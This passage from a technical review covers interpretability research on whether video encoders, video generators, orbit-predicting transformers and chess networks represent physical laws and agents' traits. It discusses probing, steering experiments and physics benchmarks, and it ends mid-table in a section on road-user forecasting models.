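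### Direction and plausibility inside an encoder

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 layer by layer. On IntPhys, probe accuracy for V-JEPA 2 was near chance in the early layers, then rose sharply to about 85 to 95% roughly a third of the way through the model. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

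The researchers also made clips of a single ball moving in a straight line. The ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the depth where plausibility did. Whether a clip's frames were in the right order also became readable at that depth. Recognising objects in photographs and counting objects in videos showed no such jump, so the transition seems to concern events over time.

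Joseph and colleagues tested whether the same attention steps support both abilities by blocking attention between nearby moments in these layers. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance, and the $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.83. Blocking attention between patches close in both space and time reduced IntPhys accuracy to 61.7% and the $R^2$ for direction to 0.14. Neither change had much effect on photograph recognition. The network therefore needs local comparisons to determine both direction and plausibility.

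Even so, it stores them in different places. For each property, the researchers fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted another, and continued until the probes failed. The directions they collected form a subspace, a smaller space within the activations. They then measured how much of the plausibility subspace lay inside the direction subspace. Two unrelated subspaces also overlap somewhat, by an expected share of

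$$\frac{\text{dimensions of the direction subspace}}{\text{dimensions of the activations}}$$

In one layer just after the transition, the overlap expected by chance was 136/1,024, or 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%, so the two codes were no more alike than expected by chance.

Joseph and colleagues go too far in taking this to rule out the idea that the network reuses direction to judge plausibility. The result shows that the two codes are separate, but the network could still use one to compute the other. For example, it could detect that a ball has suddenly reversed by comparing the ball's direction at two moments, then record the result somewhere else. Many of the violations in IntPhys, such as a cube turning into a cone, also have little to do with direction.

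Direction also takes up many dimensions. Accounting for all the information about it took about 40 to 50 features around the transition and up to 80 near the output. Many neurons respond most strongly to one direction, and together these directions cover the full circle, much as in the parts of the primate brain that process motion. An angle needs only two numbers, its sine and cosine, so the network must hold many copies or variants of them. A large number of features may therefore reflect repetition more than a complicated variable.

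Repetition would also explain why changing the direction along a single probe had little effect, since the other copies would still hold the old value. Using 20 probes together, the researchers brought a separate probe's reading to within about 12 degrees of the target on average, compared with 83 degrees before. They had fitted that probe to different clips, which makes this better evidence than checking with the probes used to make the change. However, they did not test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted that the ball would continue in the new direction.

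### Steering a model's judgement of what is possible

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) describes an experiment in steering a video model's representation of physical plausibility. Alam trained a probe on the sixth of the 12 layers in a small VideoMAE to distinguish possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones, then added the probe's direction to the activations. Steering one way raised the estimated probability that a clip was impossible to 1, and steering the other way lowered it to 0. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable".

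The experiment can't support this, because the same probe supplied both the direction and the estimate. As the worked example at the start showed, this guarantees the result arithmetically. Alam also reports that the edit worked in the first six layers but not in the last six, and takes this as evidence of where the model represents physics. But the probe read the sixth layer, which edits to later layers can't change.

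The probe was not very accurate, scoring 69.8% in the first layer and 70.1% in the sixth. It showed no sign of the sharp transition found in V-JEPA 2, and may have detected something simpler than physical impossibility. A useful version of this experiment would steer VideoMAE's encoder and then have its decoder fill in the hidden parts of the clip. If the edit changed how the model represents physical possibility, the filled-in frames should change too.

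### Is there a physics engine inside?

A physics engine is the part of a video game that works out how objects move. It stores each object's properties, such as position, velocity and mass, and applies the same rules to every object at each moment. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* describes an influential theory, from Battaglia and colleagues (2013), that people predict physical events by running approximate simulations of this kind in their heads. The rival view is that people use different rules of thumb for different situations.

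Joseph and colleagues argue that video encoders are closer to the rival view. The evidence from encoders and generators can be set against what a physics engine would have:

| Feature of a physics engine | Video encoders | Video generators |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for each object | Direction is readable from patches across the frame | Most quantities are easiest to read at the object |
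| A few numbers for each variable | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions | The edit that reversed a ball needed a vector for every position |
| The same variables in every scene | Probes for direction work in parts of the frame they were not fitted on | In two of three models, probes rank clips from new scenes well but get the scale wrong |
| Variables that other calculations use | Direction and plausibility have separate codes but need some of the same attention | Not tested |
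| Rules that update the variables | Not tested | Not tested |

The findings in the first row appear to contradict each other. Joseph and colleagues found that after the transition, they could read the ball's direction from single patches, even those away from the ball. Kneifl and colleagues found that this information was concentrated at the ball.

The two findings partly agree, because direction was also one of the easier quantities to read from the whole frame in the generators. In Wan, a rolling ball's direction scored 0.85 from the whole frame and 0.99 at the ball, whereas gravity scored 0.13 and 0.92. The mirrored disk, which had no ball under it, also gave some information about direction. Information about direction therefore spreads across the frame in both kinds of model, though apparently further in encoders, while information about gravity stays near the ball in generators. Joseph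 and colleagues did not study gravity.

Training may account for the rest of the difference. A generator has to restore every patch, and the patches containing the ball depend most on its motion. An encoder has to predict hidden patches from visible ones, so information about the ball's direction is useful in many places. This explanation is a guess, and the clips also differed. Running the same clips through both kinds of model, with both ways of reading the activations, would test it.

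A frame-wide code for direction works only when there is one ball, because with several moving objects the network must also represent which direction belongs to which object. Joseph and colleagues found a similar transition when they used probes on videos with many objects, but the scores for each object's velocity were low.

They also argue that a physics engine would work out velocity first and acceleration from it, whereas their probes could read acceleration just as early. Their clips can't show this. Every accelerating ball started from rest under a constant force, so its speed after a time $t$ was

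$$v = a t$$

When every ball starts from rest and the clips are equally long, a ball with twice the acceleration has twice the average speed, so a probe could predict either quantity perfectly from the other. This problem doesn't arise with Kneifl and colleagues' projectiles, because they start at different speeds.

The encoders don't seem to store information the way a physics engine does, and the generators resemble one only in keeping much of it near each object. But how a network stores information is a poor guide to what it can do. Othello-GPT may work out its board through many local rules, and it still uses the board to choose legal moves. Similarly, a network that encodes motion repeatedly and in scattered places could predict correctly if the right relations hold between those codes.

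The last row of the table is therefore the most important, and probes cannot provide the evidence for it. A researcher would have to change a ball's speed inside the generator and check that its position in every later frame changes to match. They could then change gravity and check that the path bends by the right amount. The closest Kneifl and colleagues came to this was reversing a ball's direction in 31 to 45% of videos, and they point out that their probes read physical states but don't test whether the laws connecting those states hold.

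## Do they learn the laws of motion, or only familiar patterns?

A network can represent how fast a ball is moving without representing the law that links speed to position. If $z_t$ is the state of a scene at time $t$, such as the positions and velocities of its objects, a law is a rule $F$ that gives the next state from the current one:

$$z_{t+\delta} = z_t + \delta F(z_t)$$

Probes for speed or gravity test whether a network represents those parts of $z_t$. A network could represent them correctly and still predict the next frame by copying the most similar ball in its training data. On ordinary clips, copying gives the same answer as applying the laws of motion. Researchers have tested two cases where the answers differ, one in which the ball moves faster than any in the training data and one in which the network has to do something new with the same scene, such as work out the force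 on an object.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer makes the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the bodies' coordinates at regular intervals, each rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay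 where they are.

They then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a small new task, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. A simple control method received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the force from the most similar labelled points. It predicted the forces well, so the labels contained enough information.

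In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 simulated orbits, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's force predictions and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times from the control method's predictions.

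The experiment shows that the transformer's predictions follow neither Newton's law nor any other short law that the search program could find consistently. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence does not establish this, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test orbits. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the program will fit chance features of each sample, and the formulas will differ for that reason alone.

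There is also a problem with the masses. By Newton's second law, a planet's acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$m_1 a = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = G\,\frac{m_2}{r^2}$$

The planet's own mass $m_1$ cancels out of its equation of motion, so even a perfect model of gravity could not calculate the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by labelling two points on every test orbit. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses, but the formula was still wrong. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which makes the rescaled force depend only on distance. The network's failure on that test is the best evidence that it had not learned a force law it could reuse.

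### Testing what a network carries over to new tasks

The force experiments apply a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data allow several. The researcher invents a small task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, fine-tunes the network on a few examples, and examines its answers for other inputs, then repeats this with many such tasks. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations. In 2024, Vafa and others had looked for gaps in a network's predictions on its original task, for example by checking whether it allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that reach the same position. The newer method compares the network's answers for such pairs on new tasks.

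Take a coin that starts heads up. "Flip" turns it over and "tap" leaves it as it is. The lists "flip, tap" and "flip, flip, flip, tap" both end with tails up, while "flip, flip, tap" ends with heads up. A task gives each side of the coin a label, 0 or 1, so there are four possible tasks. These are the results for three imaginary networks:

| What the network goes by | Same label for two lists that end in tails | Same label for a list that ends in tails and one that ends in heads | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
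|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side facing up | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Only the last action | 4 of 4 tasks | 4 of 4 tasks | 1 | 0 |
| Each list as an unrelated case | About 2 of 4 tasks | About 2 of 4 tasks | 0 | 1 |

The two measures come from these shares:

$$\text{respecting state} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state})$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different states})$$

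Heads and tails have the same label in half of the tasks, so even the first network gives them the same label that often. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A network has to do well on both, because one that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly without telling any states apart.

For Othello, the state is the board, and each task gives every board a random label. Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained on Othello games with untrained copies that learned only the small tasks. The table shows a transformer, a classic recurrent network and Mamba, a newer recurrent design:

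| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

All three trained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But learning the game didn't improve the transformer's ability to treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

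The networks seemed to rely on which moves were legal. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the trained networks confused such pairs more often than other pairs. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on other pairs. The recurrent network's scores were 0.52 and 0.80. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

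A network may store the full board and still rely mostly on which moves are legal when it learns something new, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that Othello-GPT has an editable board. The recurrent network can't reread the game, so it has to store more than the current legal moves because it will need the rest of the position later. Yet it still confused boards with the same legal moves. The result is therefore about which information the network uses for new tasks, not what it has stored.

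The measure of distinguishing state may also penalise a good representation. The test positions all came from openings that reach a single board after ten moves, so many of them differ in only a few squares. A network that represents each square separately would give similar boards similar labels, which is a mistake when the labels are random. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than other pairs, which could explain part of that gap. This objection doesn't apply to respecting state, where the boards are identical, so the transformer's failure to improve there is harder to dismiss.

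Training on games helped considerably on less arbitrary tasks. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. It correctly identified which half of the board held more black discs 96.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the untrained one. The trained network evidently has information about the board that helps with new questions, even if it doesn't treat each board as a single unit.

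### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe on the bin vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit mapped through these vectors became four fuzzy clouds of points.

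In smaller experiments on points that oscillate along a line, the error in this map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by $2^{1.33}$, or about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo this. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" because the force depends on distance. That is probably too strong. The network in the original experiment predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had a better map than the one a linear probe found in its input vectors.

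To fix this, they dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up from step to step until planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the past positions during training to teach the network to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the best binned version at every amount of data they tried.

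The network still didn't represent forces well when its input was the last 100 positions. Linear probes could read the shape and orientation of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, probes read the force better ($R^2$ about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

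The switch happens because the two methods need different amounts of data. Over short time steps, two successive positions and the acceleration are enough to calculate the next position, by the same arithmetic that recovers gravity from three frames of a ball in flight. A network with only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Fitting an ellipse works poorly with two noisy points but well with a hundred.

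These experiments show that a transformer can form something like a force without any built-in law of gravity, and that part of its earlier failure came from the format of the data. But they also support the main point, that a network with access to the whole orbit did not need forces and fitted ellipses instead. The longer context even gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and a researcher looking for an unknown law would not have that guidance.

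The evidence that the short-context network represents the force is also narrower than in the original test. It comes from linear probes without interventions, on orbits around a star whose pull never varies. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this network would learn to output forces from a few examples, a task the first network failed.

Still, a network that fits ellipses does more than memorise surface regularities. An ellipse is a compact and correct description of an orbit around a single star, and the network works out the ellipse's parameters for orbits that were not in its training data. If a second star passed by, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but a network that computed forces could add the second star's pull to the first's.

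### Balls outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about models that generate video, whereas the orbit networks read coordinates. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simple two-dimensional animations, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The animations show a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling along a curve. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. A program then measures the balls' speeds in the generated video.

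Within the training range, more data and larger models reduced errors. For constant motion, the error in speed fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and 30,000 videos to 0.012 with a 310-million-parameter model and 3 million videos. The measuring program itself has an error of 0.010 on correct videos, so there was almost no room left for improvement.

For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error within the range. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model did no better.

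The generators' behaviour instead resembled copying the nearest training case. Kang and colleagues trained one generator only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When the opening frames showed a ball moving at medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of these ranges, which breaks the law of inertia. Another generator, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned red squares into red balls and blue balls into blue squares right after the opening frames in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues set pairs of properties against each other in this way and found that the generators were most likely to preserve colour, then size, then speed, and least likely to preserve shape.

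"Nearest" can't mean nearest in velocity, however. One generator was trained on fast balls moving in both directions. In the videos it then generated, some slow balls that started out moving right turned round and moved left, even though a ball moving right at a speed of 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. Perhaps the generator compares the balls' positions in the picture, since a slow ball hardly moves in three frames.

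The generators did better at combining familiar things. In a more complex set of animations, each scene contained four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which makes 70 possible combinations. Human judges looked for videos that broke physical laws:

| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
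| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose along with the variety, from 600,000 to 6 million, but the scores on familiar combinations hardly changed, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. In the collision animations, the generators also handled missing speeds well if the training data surrounded the gap on all sides, but they could not extend the pattern to speeds beyond the training examples.

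Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to discover physical laws. The evidence supports this well for their generators, but the conclusion may not extend to a generator trained on millions of varied videos. Those videos provide plenty of evidence that colour and shape are independent, which a network cannot get from seeing only red balls and blue squares.

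### A law that was barely in the training data

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six large generators already trained on general video, including Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano. They trained each on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, using the usual objective of removing noise, with no term for physics. Before fine-tuning, none of the generators could produce a normal swing.

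The most interesting test concerns the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. For small swings it is practically constant. For larger ones it grows with the angle $\theta_0$ (in radians) from which the pendulum starts:

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \dots\right)$$

The lamp's period lengthens by 7.1% as the starting angle increases from 10° to 60°. This effect hardly appears in the training videos, where it accounts for 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement and occurs mostly in the 1% of two-second windows with swings beyond 45°.

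A hanging lamp takes longer to complete a swing when it swings through a larger angle. Li and colleagues showed six generators two seconds of a correct swing and let them continue it, and five reproduced this effect. To rule out that the generators had copied the period from those two seconds, the researchers replaced the opening with an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on the angle. The generated lamps still slowed down at large angles nearly as much as before.

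The lengths of the lamps provide a stricter test outside the training range, because a few training videos did contain large swings. In training, the length that determines the period ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated the length implied by each generated swing. If Wan had copied the nearest training case, its swings would have been 14 to 17% off. Its median error was at most 6.3%, and it went beyond the training range in the right direction every time.

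Li and colleagues trained two smaller networks from scratch on the same videos. These networks had about half of Wan's error on ordinary cases. They also reproduced the slowing of large swings after two seconds of correct motion. But they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36, and they merged the lamps into one when the first frame showed three.

This comparison partly explains Kang and colleagues' result, since their generators also learned from scratch on a narrow set of animations. Generators seem to learn something from general video that carries over, though nobody has shown what it is. Li and colleagues call a law "learned" if the output obeys it, and they did not look for the law in the network's activations. Six generators could extrapolate a pendulum's motion after fine-tuning, but that is little evidence about how they handle collisions,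 liquids or anything else in ordinary video.

### How well current generators do

Benchmarks from 2026 show that generators still get a lot of ordinary physics wrong. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight generators on simulated scenes of everyday objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding. Each generator received the first frame of a scene and a short description of the motion. The table gives three of the ten measurements, averaged over 100 scenes. The error in the path is the typical distance between an object and its correct position, divided by the distance the objects should have travelled. Overlap is the share of area that the generated object and the correct one have in common. Visual similarity compares whole frames.

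| Generator | Error in the 3D path (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Visual similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 1.98 | 0.191 | 0.722 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.196 | 0.735 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.30 | 0.169 | 0.901 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.47 | 0.153 | 0.879 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.63 | 0.157 | 0.902 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.64 | 0.183 | 0.925 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.76 | 0.169 | 0.912 |
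| Cosmos 2.5 | 2.84 | 0.171 | 0.909 |

The generators whose frames looked most like the correct ones tended to make the largest errors in the object's path, with a correlation of 0.89 between similarity and error. Most of each frame is background, so a video can score well on similarity even if the object goes to the wrong place.

Every generator did worst on free fall, the simplest of the five tasks. Jain and Wu attribute this to early mistakes, which affect the whole fall. The errors are suspiciously large, though, so the ranking is more informative than the values. In free fall, an object that never moved would have an error of at most about 1. All eight generators averaged about 2 or more across the tasks, so their free-fall errors were at least that large. Other networks estimated the depth in each generated video, and their mistakes may have inflated the numbers. The benchmark also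 compares each video with a single simulated outcome, so a different but plausible bounce counts as an error.

Physics-IQ uses films of real experiments, such as a row of dominoes falling. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), a generator that works from a still image receives one hand-picked frame from just before the event and has to produce the next five seconds. The benchmark's makers filmed every experiment twice to measure how much the real outcome varies. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and revised 57.6% of its samples. The revision reversed about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons among the six generators they tested, so older rankings on Physics-IQ are unreliable. On the revised version, the best of 17 generators in mid-September 2026 scored 45.5%, according to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which introduced that model.

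*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each caption into questions about the generated video, which another AI model answers. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 on whether the right objects were present, but only 0.68 to 0.78 on actions and physics. Wan 2.1 scored 0.86 on objects and 0.46 to 0.53 on actions and physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures positions and angles in videos from eight generators on 40 tasks. It also found that smooth motion often fails explicit physical tests.

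### Why a generator that encodes physics still gets it wrong

These failures need explaining, because probes can read speed, gravity and physical plausibility from some generators' activations. One possibility is that a generator represents these variables but hasn't learned how they change. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on videos of a block rocking on a shaking floor. The block should suddenly lose some rotational speed each time it hits the floor. Wan reproduced the rocking but only 31% of this loss, although the autoencoder preserved all of it. A collision takes up very few frames, so it adds little to the training objective, while a swing affects every frame.

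Another possibility is that the generator has learned the law but starts from the wrong state. When given two seconds of correct motion, HunyuanVideo reproduced the slowing of large swings. When given a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, it generated a lamp that hung motionless. The generator has to estimate the speed from that frame, and in the training videos the lamp always started at rest near the bottom. Errors in the state also accumulate in long videos, because the generators produce these videos in two-second segments. When Li and colleagues started each segment from the true frames instead of generated ones, the later horizontal error fell by 61 to 76%.

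The state inside the network may also be incomplete. Jain and Wu probed Wan 2.2 on their simulated scenes and could read an object's position well from every layer, but its velocity only weakly. Kneifl and colleagues had read the speed of a rolling ball almost perfectly from Wan 2.1, but they averaged over a whole clip in a few simple scenes. Jain and Wu probed single moments in varied scenes, which is harder and closer to what a generator needs for a collision. They also removed the directions that encode position from Wan's activations. This damaged its noise removal far more than removing other directions of similar size, so the network uses position, even though its objects still follow the wrong paths.

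A generator can also contain information about physical plausibility that doesn't affect the videos it produces. Using probes on the smallest Wan generator, Esmati and colleagues could usually distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. Yet the same generator scored only 29% for physical common sense on VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 captions about solids and liquids. Its training doesn't teach it to check a half-finished video for plausibility and start again. But the two results come from very different scenes, so they don't prove that the generator could have detected its own mistakes.

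In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied pendulums, found one way impossible motion can become fixed in this generator's output. They tracked its attention maps over the 50 denoising steps it took to generate a video of a basketball falling and bouncing. During the first few steps, the maps showed several possible positions for the ball in each frame. By about the fifth step only one remained, so the path was settled while the picture was still mostly noise. Switching off a small group of attention heads that link the word "basketball" to these positions made the path collapse, while switching off many others changed only the appearance.

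In some videos the ball stopped in mid-air. Li and colleagues blame the way the transformer encodes position. It rotates the vectors for each patch by an angle proportional to the patch's place in the frame, which makes attention depend on the distance between patches. For one pair of numbers in two otherwise identical vectors, the contribution to attention is proportional to

$$\cos(\lambda\,\theta\,\Delta p)$$

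where $\Delta p$ is the distance, $\theta$ a fixed frequency and $\lambda$ is normally 1. With $\theta = 0.1$, two patches ten places apart contribute 0.54 as much as two in the same place. Each frame therefore pays most attention to the same spot in other frames. If one frame settles early on a ball high in the air, it draws the ball in neighbouring frames to the same height. In one failed video, the correct low position in a frame was ahead at the second step, and lost at the third to a high position that matched an earlier frame.

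Reducing $\lambda$ weakens this pull. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the contribution in the example rises from 0.54 to 0.73, so more distant positions stay in the running. Li and colleagues made a change of this kind during the first five steps only:

| Version of Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Physical common sense on VideoPhy |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on videos of physical events | 35.6% |
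| Changed position encoding | 39.9% |
| Both | 42.0% |
| Original, with more detailed captions | 44.3% |
| Both, with more detailed captions | 62.7% |

The improvement from changing the position encoding is good evidence that early commitment causes some of the failures. Li and colleagues attribute most failures to early commitment, but 58% of the videos made from the original captions still failed even with the changed encoding and the fine-tuning. More detailed captions helped more than the changed encoding, although Li and colleagues think this is mainly because the generator follows such captions better, not because its physics improves. Their account of the mechanism also relies mostly on a single basketball scene in a small model.

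A ball that hangs in the air could result from any of these causes, and experiments could separate them. If the ball falls normally when the generator is first given two seconds of correct motion, the generator had the wrong state. If changing the early attention makes the ball fall, the generator settled the path too soon. If the ball still hangs in both experiments, the generator has probably not learned the law for that kind of scene.

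## Do they represent agents?

The path of a falling ball depends on its state and a few physical laws, but a person's next move also depends on their skill, goals and beliefs, which no camera records. A model that predicts people, players or vehicles can therefore reduce its errors by estimating these properties from past behaviour.

Suppose that in some chess position strong players find the best move 80% of the time and weak players 30%. If half of all players are strong, the best forecast for an unknown player is 55%. Now suppose this player has already made a blunder that 5% of strong players and 25% of weak players would make. The probability that the player is strong drops to

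$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.25} = \frac{1}{6}$$

and the forecast for the best move drops with it:

$$\frac{1}{6} \times 0.8 + \frac{5}{6} \times 0.3 \approx 0.38$$

Training rewards a network for making this adjustment, even if the data never mention skill.

A network that tracks an agent's position and speed may represent the agent just as it would a ball. Traits, such as skill or being a cyclist, are lasting properties that help predict behaviour in many situations. Goals and beliefs explain why the same person acts differently in the same surroundings. Beliefs are especially hard to test for, because a true belief predicts the same behaviour as the facts do. If someone wants a biscuit and knows which cupboard the biscuits are in, a model can predict where they will walk by tracking either their belief or the biscuits. The two predictions differ only if the biscuits have been moved without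 the person's knowledge.

### A chess player's skill

The clearest evidence that a model represents a trait of an agent comes from Karvonen's chess networks, which learned from the text of human games and also represent the board. The dataset included the players' Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins, but the networks never received them. Karvonen first fitted a linear probe to predict White's rating from a network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the ratings were between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could not have a large average error.

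A second probe only had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained copy. Player skill can be decoded from the network, and training made this much easier.

To change the network's estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players:

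$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{h}_{\text{weak}}$$

Adding a multiple of this skill vector to the activations should make the network predict the moves of a stronger player, and subtracting it those of a weaker one. Karvonen had the steered networks play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated at roughly 1300. These are the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win:

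| Network and starting position | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The often-quoted 2.6-fold improvement is the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%, which occurred only in the larger network after a random opening. The vector hardly helped from a normal start. Karvonen suggests that the network had little room to improve there because it was already predicting games by players better than itself (average rating 1,690).

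The vector probably works better after random openings because they look like bad play. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with such openings, it classified 99.4% as games by weak players. The network seems to continue these games as a weak player would, and the vector partly corrects this. On these unfamiliar games, the network evidently can't distinguish a weak player from someone choosing moves at random.

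The losses after subtracting the vector are weak evidence, because damaging a network usually makes it play worse. However, the steered networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The gains are more convincing, because random damage is unlikely to make a network play better, so skill is at least partly editable. Full control would require the network to play like humans at a chosen rating, including their typical mistakes, but Karvonen measured only wins.

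### Playing badly with a good view of the board

A network could imitate a weak player by representing the board less accurately, or by representing it well and choosing a worse move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a given rating. The rating is an input, so the model doesn't have to infer skill. They used over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one.

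Linear probes detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with an average accuracy of about 96%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points between player ratings. These results alone don't show much, because Maia-2 also receives the board as an input, and a probe might detect the concepts from that input at any rating.

The interventions are better evidence. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, and this raised accuracy on the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The retraining supplied the correct moves, so the new layer may have learned some chess itself. But most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to lower ones. Without any retraining, amplifying features related to the relevant concept raised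 accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

A low rating therefore seems to change how Maia-2 uses the board more than how well it represents the board. In its successor, Maia-3, the rating also affects where in the network the computation happens. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off attention heads one at a time. When the rating was raised from 700 to 2500, the heads that affected a knight's simultaneous attack on king and queen were on average 0.88 of a layer deeper in the eight-layer network.

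### Road users

Self-driving systems use transformers to forecast where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studied three of these transformers. They take in each road user's recent movement, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They output six possible paths with a probability for each, rather than video.

Taş and Wagner turned the movements into categories that a probe could learn:

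| Property | Categories |
|---|---|
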